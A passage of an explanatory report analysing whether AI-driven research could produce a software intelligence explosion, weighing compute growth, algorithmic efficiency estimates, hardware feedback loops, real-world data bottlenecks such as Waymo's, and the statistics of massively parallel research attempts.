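Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and one slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after adjusting for differences between families and tests. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. These results support the first equation. Because the algorithms within each family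 barely differed, the results do not test the second equation, in which more compute leads to better algorithms.

They estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training runs grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, software supplied about 47% of the growth, measured logarithmically, behind longer time horizons. Tadepalli used 46% to calculate capability returns. In Whitfill's model, however, even software's contribution would shrink if the stock of chips stayed fixed, because efficiency keeps improving at the same rate only while experiment compute grows.

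The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach this horizon seven years later than under the simple trend. Both dates are based on a time horizon that doubles every seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled about every four months, so the dates are probably too late, although a slowdown in compute could still cause a long delay.

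The model leaves out research labour, which rules out a software explosion by assumption, so it cannot show that one is impossible. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version that includes human researchers, which gives the same result as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates. If a million AI researchers were added on a fixed stock of chips, labour would outgrow compute, and the outcome would again depend on how well thinking can replace experiments.

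### How a laboratory measures its own progress

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods make an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. His reason is that AI companies probably compare each model with a recent one, not with a design from ten years ago. He works through an invented case:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it uses new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations.
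2. From the performance of earlier models, it calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. The new algorithms therefore look 3.3 times as efficient.
3. To imitate fixed hardware, the company should instead train with the new algorithms at the old scale of 10^25. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model. The gain is now 2.5-fold.

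The difference is modest because the comparison already includes everything the company knew in 2025. For example, the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM raises the performance of both the old and new algorithms. Inflation comes only from methods the company found during the year, and compute has had just one year to grow and increase their benefit.

The longer a company waits to measure a scale-dependent improvement, the more it may overstate the gain. According to figures from Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63% a year as training runs expanded. If a company discovered an improvement whose advantage grew at the same rate and measured it a year later, it would overstate the gain by a factor of 1.6. After ten years the factor would be about 130, but after three months it would be only 1.13. Davidson suspects that companies measure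 their progress every few months.

Even his small correction, from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, removes about a quarter of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That would lower r by a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9 for example. The numbers are invented, but most central estimates of r are close enough to 1 for a correction of this size to change the prediction.

The assumption about company practice is also hard to check. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year and guesses that companies calculate them as in step 2, but the companies have not published their calculations. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms its models use or how much each one contributed. Davidson's defence also covers only estimates built from such short comparisons. The estimates of r for computer vision use an average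 rate of improvement between 2012 and 2022, so more of their apparent progress could come from growing scale.

On the other hand, the 2.5-fold gain in step 3 could be too low, because a company chooses its new algorithms to work well at the new, larger scale. With fixed hardware, its researchers would look for methods that suited the chips they had, and might find better ones than the new algorithms that still help when the model is shrunk. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company short of hardware, whose algorithms achieved leading performance without the largest amounts of compute.

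Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed for this correction. In his example, the extra training run would use a third of the compute used to train the new model. A company could repeat the run at several smaller scales with much less compute, and the results would show directly how fast the benefit shrinks.

### What Anthropic's disclosures add

In the December 2026 article that credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these were the most capable models available at the time. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally assumed the models used more, according to 自由時報. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the company later clarified that the count covers reinforcement learning as well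 as the first stage of training.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, provides evidence against the view that progress needs ever larger training runs. It reports that Anthropic's best score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 186.3 for an unreleased model in November. It also reports Kaplan's view that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

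But a ceiling does not show how fast the runs grew. A company whose typical run grew from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 operations could make the same statement, and a ninefold increase is large enough for scale-dependent gains to appear. The statement also covers only most Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest may have used more, and guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.

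Anthropic's total hardware did not stay fixed either. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and a company can run many more experiments while keeping each run the same size. 机器之心 links the high value Kaplan places on compute for research to the huge amounts still needed for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's experience is therefore good evidence that the final training run can stay fairly small, but weak evidence about the imagined laboratory, whose compute for everything else would also be fixed.

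Reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest gains since 2024, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test it. Pretraining loss, where lower is better, misses these gains. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

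GPT-4.5 is much better than o3 at predicting text but scores lower overall. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 clearly did not come from better pretraining. The jump may still have needed scale, because reinforcement learning can reward a model only when it succeeds, and a very weak model rarely does. Forethought thinks these methods probably depend on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Nobody has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the ones Gundlach and colleagues fitted.

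OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that it had been falling by about 0.022 a year and then, from February, by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This could mean that AI is starting to speed up AI research. In a reply, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to expand its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and trained several larger models. If so, much of the acceleration is a delayed benefit of growing compute. The loss curve alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it does not record how much compute each model used.

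### Comparing the yearly estimates

The highest published estimate considered here is that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) derived it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, which let them compare models that had no tests in common.

The last column of the table shows the share of progress due to software under each estimate if training runs grow 4.1-fold a year. The shares compare growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

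| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly efficiency gain | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | Predicting text | 2.1-fold | 34% |
| Ho's team, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.8-fold | 42% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 47% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many tests | 6-fold | 56% |

Only the sixfold estimate gives software more than half the credit, as Kaplan does, and its figure is only slightly above half. It is likely to be higher than the first two estimates because test scores capture improvements made after pretraining, which those estimates miss. If outsiders overestimated the compute used for recent models, as McCandlish says they did for Claude, calculations using their figures would understate how efficient those models were. Software's share would also be higher if training runs grew more slowly than 4.1-fold a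 year. If they grew twofold a year, a sixfold software gain would account for 72% of the credit.

Sixfold a year is still too high a forecast for fixed hardware. If a quarter of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, depended on larger runs, as in Davidson's example, the rate would fall to 3.9-fold. It would fall further if compute for experiments stopped growing. More research labour from AI would raise it, but none of these estimates can measure that effect, because people did most of the research in the periods they cover.

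### When hardware must grow too

If software progress cannot keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, AI might still speed up its own development by helping expand that stock. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. AI can also help engineers design better chips and eventually build and run the factories that make them. Wider use of AI also brings in new data. This loop is slower than the software loop because someone has to manufacture each new design, and factories and power supplies take time to build.

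The revenue link on its own tends to produce steady growth. If a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips, each chip earns the same amount, and prices don't change, its stock of chips grows by the same percentage every year. Better software could speed this up by making each chip earn more, but much more AI labour could also lower the price customers pay for it.

Steady growth of this kind helps software research without making it explode. Assume again that AI does all the research and that better software expands experiments as well as research labour. If r is below 1, software progress no longer fades as it would on fixed hardware. The growth equation implies that it settles at a constant rate:

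growth of software = r ÷ (1−r) × growth of chips

If the stock of chips doubles every year and r is 0.5, software also doubles every year. If r is 0.7, software improves about 5-fold a year, and if r is 0.9, about 500-fold. In each case the rate stays constant. The product of two exponentially growing quantities also grows exponentially, so ordinary growth in chips cannot make steady progress accelerate.

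If r is above 1, software progress accelerates even without new chips. Exponential growth in hardware therefore greatly affects how fast an explosion happens, but not whether it happens. Progress of 500-fold a year would be extraordinary whether or not it kept accelerating, and the practical difference between an r of 0.9 and an r of 1.1 might be small for several years.

Hardware can change the answer only if its own growth accelerates, which could happen if AI researchers also improve the chips. Let the returns to hardware research be the number of times chip performance doubles when cumulative effort in that field doubles. Better chips then run more AI researchers, who improve both chips and software. In the simplest version of this model, the two loops reinforce each other, and the condition for an explosion is:

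returns to software research + returns to hardware research > 1

Returns of 0.7 for software and 0.4 for hardware would be enough for the two loops to keep accelerating together, although neither could do so alone. This assumes that AI does all the research in both fields and that nothing else, such as factory capacity, slows hardware progress.

Delays limit how explosive the combined loop can be. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if every round of improvement takes the same time, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. If designing, making and installing new chips always took a year, performance might rise 10-fold in the first year, 100-fold in the second and 1,000-fold in the third. Progress would accelerate but remain finite on any given date. In the software model, runaway progress requires each doubling to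 take less time than the one before. For hardware, that would mean building factories faster and faster as well as designing better chips.

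## Capabilities that need data from the real world

An AI system cannot learn a skill from data that lacks the necessary facts, even with better algorithms, better chips and more factories. Nurses learn to recognize a patient in trouble by watching patients, and shopkeepers find out whether a new product will sell by stocking it. Books describe some of this knowledge, but much of the rest exists only in workplaces, bodies, markets and laboratories.

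Feedback from the real world can also be slow. Suppose doctors need two years to see whether a new version of a treatment helps patients live longer. Five versions, each based on the results of the one before, take ten years. The doctors can test several versions at once, and cleverer doctors might need fewer rounds of testing. But each round still takes two years unless they find an early sign that predicts the outcome.

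How much a data shortage matters depends partly on *sample efficiency* (how little data a system needs to learn a new skill) and partly on what kind of data is missing.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson separates three kinds of shortage, a division he credits to Herbie Bradley. An AI system that is learning to build financial models in spreadsheets could suffer from any of them:

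- Quantity: it has some finished spreadsheets but needs more of the same standard.
- Quality: it has plenty of spreadsheets, but mediocre analysts made them.
- Coverage: it has excellent finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one step by step.

Companies can often buy better and broader data. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data.

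Having too little data overall is the least serious kind of data shortage for the imagined laboratory. Software progress includes finding ways to reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Gaps in what the data covers could matter earlier, before AI takes over research. Davidson notes that AI companies have abundant code to train on but far fewer examples of good research judgement.

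### Board games and driverless cars

Some skills need no human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without human games. Its programmers gave it the rules, and it played millions of games against itself. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Self-play gave AlphaZero as many games as its chips allowed, an opponent that improved whenever it did, and the chance to explore positions that no person had ever reached.

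AlphaZero was not sample-efficient, since it played far more games than any grandmaster plays in a lifetime. This didn't matter because each game took little compute and its result came quickly.

Knowing the rules of a game is not always enough to play it well. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game of war and alliances, only to see his plans fail within minutes. A chess strategy that cannot lose to a perfect opponent cannot lose to anyone, but in a game with alliances the best move depends on what the other players want, which a player cannot learn from the rules.

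Driving has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because road workers, police officers and other drivers do not follow a short list of rules. Waymo started as a Google project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, after years of test driving and billions of simulated miles. Engineers can simulate a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, but they first have to know that such moments occur and how people behave in them.

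Waymo now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It has about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) and adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*).

The most detailed figures come from California, where Waymo gave a state-record 1.5 million rides in September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 201 collisions there in the third quarter, counting even the slightest contact. The rate of 6 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. The cars still needed help from remote staff about once every 200 miles.

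Self-driving cars still have trouble with unusual situations. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It issued a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still provides more than half a million trips a week on other roads.

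Every quarter, Waymo's cars drive as far as a typical American would in nearly 4,000 years, assuming 13,000 miles a year. People need far less practice to learn to keep out of a closed lane full of workers, although they also bring years of experience of the world to their first driving lesson. Waymo's difficulties are therefore evidence about how much data current methods need, and a better learner could need much less.

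Better learning would do less to shorten safety testing. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company needs to drive it about 300 million miles without one. At 50 million miles a quarter, this takes a year and a half, however quickly the car learned to drive.

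### The argument that practice requires the real world

Reed thinks that most skills resemble driving more than chess. He expects AI to take over AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce a system better than people at everything. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Becoming good at most things requires practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
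3. Better sample efficiency cannot solve this, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data (training data that AI produces) cannot solve it either.
5. Therefore AI will become superhuman in most fields outside coding only by working throughout the economy.

For premise 1, Reed points to how uneven AI abilities are and how much work companies do to repair individual weaknesses. Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on a single task to correct one failure. If training on some skills reliably improved all the others, companies would have little reason to spend money this way. Reed concedes that reinforcement learning might generalise better than Mechanize's account implies. The evidence also concerns current training methods, which AI researchers would be trying to replace.

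Premise 2 depends on the difference between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. The internet has plenty of advice on negotiating but few complete records of negotiations, which would include what each side knew and what happened afterwards. Reed compares training on text about a task to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text is the finished work.

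Premise 3 is convincing for facts but less so for skills. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency makes 1,000 examples as useful as a million, but it does nothing for a system with no examples. Reed's example is choosing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's army. The answer depends on conditions at the front that no AI company has recorded. But people who start a new job have no examples of that exact job either. They learn it from general knowledge and a few weeks of practice, and a good enough learning algorithm might do the same once someone let it start the job.

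Reed gives two reasons for premise 4. The first is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI researchers cut off from the world would have to judge their progress by tests. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. An isolated system might keep raising its scores on such tests while its real ability stopped improving.

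The SWE-bench finding shows that a test can exaggerate ability, but Reed's argument holds only if the exaggeration grows as systems train for the test. If maintainers always rejected half the solutions that passed the test, a rise in the score from 40% to 80% would still mean real success had doubled, from 20% to 40%.

Reed's second reason is that some facts do not exist until people respond to something. Nobody can look up how millions of customers will react to a new product, because many of them don't know until they see it. Even a perfect learner would have to offer the product for sale and wait. Reed traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek. The objection is weaker for tasks such as repairing an engine, where success doesn't depend on what people turn out to want.

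### The reply that learning algorithms transfer

Davidson agrees that today's training methods would need an impractical amount of data to automate the economy. He expects AI researchers to replace those methods first:

1. AI companies can observe AI research in full, so a software intelligence explosion needs little outside data.
2. The explosion would produce learning algorithms that are at least as sample-efficient as people.
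3. Learning algorithms developed on digital tasks would also work on real-world tasks.
4. AI would then need no more experience of a job than a person does, and companies could collect it within months.
5. Therefore AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion.

Premise 2 requires an enormous improvement in sample efficiency. Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, according to Forethought. Closing that gap would take 17 to 20 doublings. The gap may be smaller, because the comparison leaves out what people learn by seeing and touching.

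Human brains show that it is possible to learn from little data, and Davidson names several ways AI might do the same. AI researchers could improve training itself, or they could make models better at learning from what they read while working, which already takes far less data than training. They could also create synthetic examples from a small amount of real data, or search for an entirely new approach.

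The historical record gives only weak support to the premise that AI researchers could use better algorithms to make training more sample-efficient. Davidson is unsure how much sample efficiency has improved over time, and Reed thinks most past gains came from better data rather than better algorithms. If Reed is right, the premise depends on AI researchers doing something that human researchers have barely begun to do.

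For premise 3, Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game from scratch. Engineers developed the Transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering but can also learn physics and medicine.

These examples make transfer plausible, but they are a selection of famous successes. AlphaZero's algorithm had a perfect simulator for every game, and Transformers for images learned from huge collections of pictures. A method can therefore work in a new field and still need a lot of data there. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm that transfers to new fields and stays sample-efficient in them, and his only example is the human brain.

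Reed asks how isolated AI researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without varied, real problems to test it on. Davidson proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. For example, researchers might develop it on coding and mathematics, then measure how quickly it learns an online game, specialist accounting software or an old government computer system. They would add a few real-world tasks and repeat the process until the algorithm transferred well.

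Testing a system on tasks it has never seen is a good answer to the worry about Goodhart's law, because it is hard to train for such a test. However, most digital tasks give quick feedback and let the system start again after a mistake. An algorithm could learn all of them efficiently and still do badly at a job where results take a year and mistakes are permanent. The real-world tests would have to include some jobs like that, and those tests would take as long as the jobs do.

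### A thousand people for four months

To support premise 4, Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months.

The arithmetic is right, since a thousand people working for four months produce 4,000 months of work, or 333 years. These are working years, so at 40 hours a week the recordings would last about 690,000 hours, or 79 years of continuous footage. That is about eight 40-year careers, which should be ample for a system that learns as efficiently as a person.

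Together the recordings are as long as eight careers, but none lasts more than four months, so none follows a decision to a result that arrives a year later. They might show 1,000 managers hiring people without showing how the new employees turned out. Old company records could supply some of the missing results.

The recordings would also contain few examples of rare events. An emergency that each worker meets once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times. One that happens once in 1,000 working years would have only a 28% chance of appearing at all. In some jobs, including driving, whether a system is safe enough to use depends on how it handles such events.

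Recordings also show people doing a job, but Reed's first premise is about practice. A system that has watched others may still need to try the job and make its own mistakes. Davidson expects jobs specific to one person to take longer, because AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

Companies might also refuse to share what they know. Davidson considers this the bigger uncertainty, since a company's advantage often comes from its private data. He expects AI companies to pay very high prices for this data, or to train a separate system that only the company supplying it can use. Once one company in a competitive industry had such a system, its rivals would find it hard to keep refusing.

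He also describes a case in which bargaining fails. Three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third company would take $4 of that because it would control the one scarce ingredient. An equal share of the $9 is $3, so each company has a reason to let the other two sell first. Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is. Reed thinks the owners of data have far more power than they realise and should use it.

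A year therefore seems possible for jobs with short tasks and quick results, if AI becomes as sample-efficient as people. It looks too short for work that depends on slow outcomes or rare emergencies.

### Two slowdowns inside the explosion

Davidson accepts that a lack of data would also slow down the explosion itself, in two ways.

The first slowdown would begin when AI needs data better than the best people can produce. Companies now improve their data by filtering out poor material, paying experts and turning existing software into practice tasks, all of which draw on skills people already have. Beyond that level, AI would have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training the next model on its answer. This can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it uses scarce compute.

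The second slowdown, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax, would come from new techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. A few AI-written papers would not be enough to train a system with poor sample efficiency, so AI would have to generate a large and varied set of examples. Until then, AI might be worse at research with its own inventions than with older human ones.

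Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. If AI would otherwise take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent, the steps might instead take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be much shorter than the first. He would be surprised if the slowdowns more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

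The toy model of the imagined laboratory can test this. The table shows the accelerating case, in which the work grows by half with each doubling of software, with a lack of data added in two ways.

| Doubling of software | Months with no lack of data | Months if every step takes 50% longer | Months if the extra difficulty grows by 50% with each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
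| 3rd | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 4th | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

Davidson is right if the handicap stays the same, because the steps still get shorter. If it grows, acceleration can disappear. With r at about 1.7, as in this example, the handicap would have to increase the work by a further third with each doubling to cancel the acceleration. If r were 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, 12% would be enough.

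The handicap could grow because each new technique would build on earlier ones that people never wrote about, and because better-than-human answers might become harder to check. It could shrink because AI would be working to improve sample efficiency and would accumulate a library of its own examples. Davidson also considers whether data gets harder to improve as it approaches the best human standard. If so, this difficulty has already slowed past progress, and progress might speed up once data passes the human level.

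Better data may also have inflated the estimates of r. Davidson thinks a large part of the measured gains in efficiency could come from better data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of them do. Those data-driven gains relied on a growing supply of human expertise. If nothing replaced it, r could fall below 1, just as it could without scale-dependent improvements.

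Davidson assumes instead that data would keep improving at a higher but constant cost. Cunningham and colleagues partly support this. They think filtering text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce new practice tasks. Davidson adds that data in many fields is already close to the best human standard, and if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But nobody has measured how the cost of better data changes above human level, so his claim that acceleration would continue is plausible but not established.

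### What the research loop needs

Reed and Davidson disagree less about AI research than about the rest of the economy. Reed excludes coding from his argument and notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer there. AI research could therefore accelerate even if Reed is right about most of the economy.

Cunningham and colleagues make this precise with their distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates on its own if:

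direct effect + effect through narrow capabilities > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in the speed of improvement when efficiency rises by 1%. The direct effect is how much existing algorithms help or hinder the search for new ones. The other effect comes from AI researchers becoming more capable. Broad capabilities do not appear in the condition.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition has a third term:

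direct effect + effect through narrow capabilities + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1% gain in efficiency. The third term is negative if pass-through falls as algorithms improve, which could happen if a lack of real-world data becomes the main obstacle.

If the first two terms add up to 1.3 and the third is −0.5, efficiency grows twice as fast after a tenfold rise as it did at the start. Broad capabilities are still improving at that point, but their growth rate has fallen by 37% and continues to fall.

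Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that pass-through stays roughly constant, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But an index of standard tests is weak evidence about nursing or running a factory. They also think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Faster progress in narrow capabilities could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields change slowly.

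Progress on narrow tasks could still spread to other capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve test scores might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning while in use. Davidson's argument depends on this discovery. Without it, data would have to come from the economy one field at a time, as Reed expects.

The table shows which abilities a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would need to keep improving its software.

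| Ability | Source of feedback | Needed for the research loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | The laboratory's own computers | Yes |
| Mastering newly invented AI techniques | Experiments and AI-written examples | Yes |
| Choosing research projects | Results of the laboratory's own projects, sometimes after months | Yes |
| Knowing what customers want | Sales and use of products | Only to earn money for more chips |
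| Building chip factories | Factories and their suppliers | Only to expand hardware |
| Driving, nursing or running a restaurant | Roads, patients and diners | No |

Of the abilities needed, choosing research projects is the one AI is least certain to acquire. The laboratory owns the relevant data, but the data is scarce and goes out of date as the field changes. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that an intelligence explosion might therefore be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Good judgement about a changing field requires learning from few examples, and the explosion is supposed to produce that ability.

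Davidson answers that people would keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data, while AI contributed its speed, numbers and knowledge. Without people, AI could compensate for poor judgement by checking its work constantly and thinking for very long periods, which would slow research seriously but might not stop it. This makes a strong start to the explosion plausible. The argument is weaker for later stages, when the research tasks still done by people could limit the pace and the extra checking would use chips needed for experiments.

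The laboratory could gather evidence about research judgement faster by running many projects in parallel. A thousand one-year projects would give it a thousand outcomes to learn from instead of one, but it would need enough chips for all of them and would still wait a year for the results.

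## Whether a very large number of research attempts can overcome the tail

A laboratory that ran a thousand research projects at once would have a thousand chances to get lucky, and AI could raise that number enormously. A solution that thousands of human researchers have missed might turn up somewhere among billions of automated attempts, even if any single attempt would almost certainly fail. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

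1. A solution exists, and each attempt has some chance of finding it.
2. AI can make far more attempts than people have made.
3. The attempts differ enough for one to succeed where others fail.
4. The laboratory can recognise a success.
5. One success is enough.
6. Therefore enough attempts will overcome the obstacle.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, because AI agents that run many cheap experiments could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would reach directly.

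Premise 2 is likely true, since one company could probably run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. The other premises hold for only some research problems.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then for N attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1−p)^N

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 1 billion attempts |
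|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. If each of the imagined laboratory's million AI researchers makes one attempt a month, reaching that chance takes about three months for a one-in-a-million solution and about 250 years for a one-in-a-billion solution.

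Past failures are weak evidence about which case applies. If 10,000 independent attempts have failed, one can be fairly confident that p is below about one in 3,300, but it could still be one in a million, one in a trillion or zero. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, which is in effect a claim that p is zero for some researchers and some tasks.

The effect of making more attempts is more predictable across many problems than for a single one. Suppose the chance of solving each of a field's unsolved problems in one attempt ranges from one in ten thousand to one in a trillion, with the problems spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A million attempts at each problem would solve a little over a quarter of them, and a billion would solve about two-thirds. The laboratory would keep making progress, but it would need ten times as many attempts to solve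 roughly each additional eighth of the problems.

### How much better the best idea gets

Success at many research goals is a matter of degree. A laboratory that wants a better training method tries many ideas and keeps the best, so the benefit of trying a billion ideas instead of a thousand is how much better the best one is.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled research this way to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers draw at random from a range of possible techniques, and each new best technique is harder to beat than the last.

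*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves that after K draws from a pool of ideas, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, almost regardless of how the quality of ideas is distributed. If people have tried 10,000 ideas and AI tries a million more of the same kind, there is a 99% chance that AI will have found the best one.

The size of the improvement depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better. The typical best of N ideas is the quality that only one idea in N exceeds:

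- Exponential tail: the share of ideas better than x is e^(−x), so the best of N is about ln N.
- Pareto tail: the share better than x is x^(−b), so the best of N is about N^(1/b). A smaller b means a fatter tail.
- Bounded tail: no idea exceeds some maximum, so the best of N approaches that maximum and stops.

In the table, the best of 1,000 ideas has a quality of 1. The table includes two other common distributions, the normal (the bell curve) and the lognormal, in which the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve.

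| Distribution of quality | Best of 1 million | Best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, with b = 2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Lognormal | 5.3 | 18 |
| Exponential | 2 | 3 |
| Normal | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Bounded (uniform) | 1.001 | 1.001 |

With an exponential tail, improving ideas helps far more than generating more of them. If a new AI system doubled the quality of every idea, its best idea out of 1,000 would match the old system's best out of a million. With a Pareto tail and b = 2, the same improvement would only be equivalent to making four times as many attempts.

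The answer also depends on the units. Jones notes that a quantity has a Pareto tail if its logarithm has an exponential tail. So if the number of *doublings* an idea adds to algorithmic efficiency has an exponential tail, efficiency itself rises as a power of N. Nobody has measured the distribution for AI research ideas in either unit.

The shape of the tail determines whether a very large number of attempts could sustain a software intelligence explosion. Suppose each AI researcher tries one idea a month, testing is free, and better software allows proportionally more researchers. With a Pareto tail, doubling the cumulative number of attempts doubles software 1/b times, so r, the returns to research, is 1/b. An explosion then requires b below 1, which means a tail so fat that the average value of a random idea is infinite. With an exponential tail, r is about 0.07 after a million attempts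 and keeps falling, so the laboratory would get a large jump from its new researchers and then slow down.

New ideas are often combinations of old ones, which suggests a way around this limit. If a recipe can include or leave out each of 20 ingredients, there are about a million possible recipes. Doubling the ingredients to 40 squares that number, to about a trillion. Jones shows that if researchers evaluate all the recipes from a steadily growing list of ingredients, even an exponential tail can support steady exponential growth.

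But most recipes are bad. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof, hearing about the huge number of combinations, asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concluded that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones, rather than our ability to think of them. If the imagined laboratory can test 10,000 ideas a month, it can test every recipe from just 13 ingredients in a month, and each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes.

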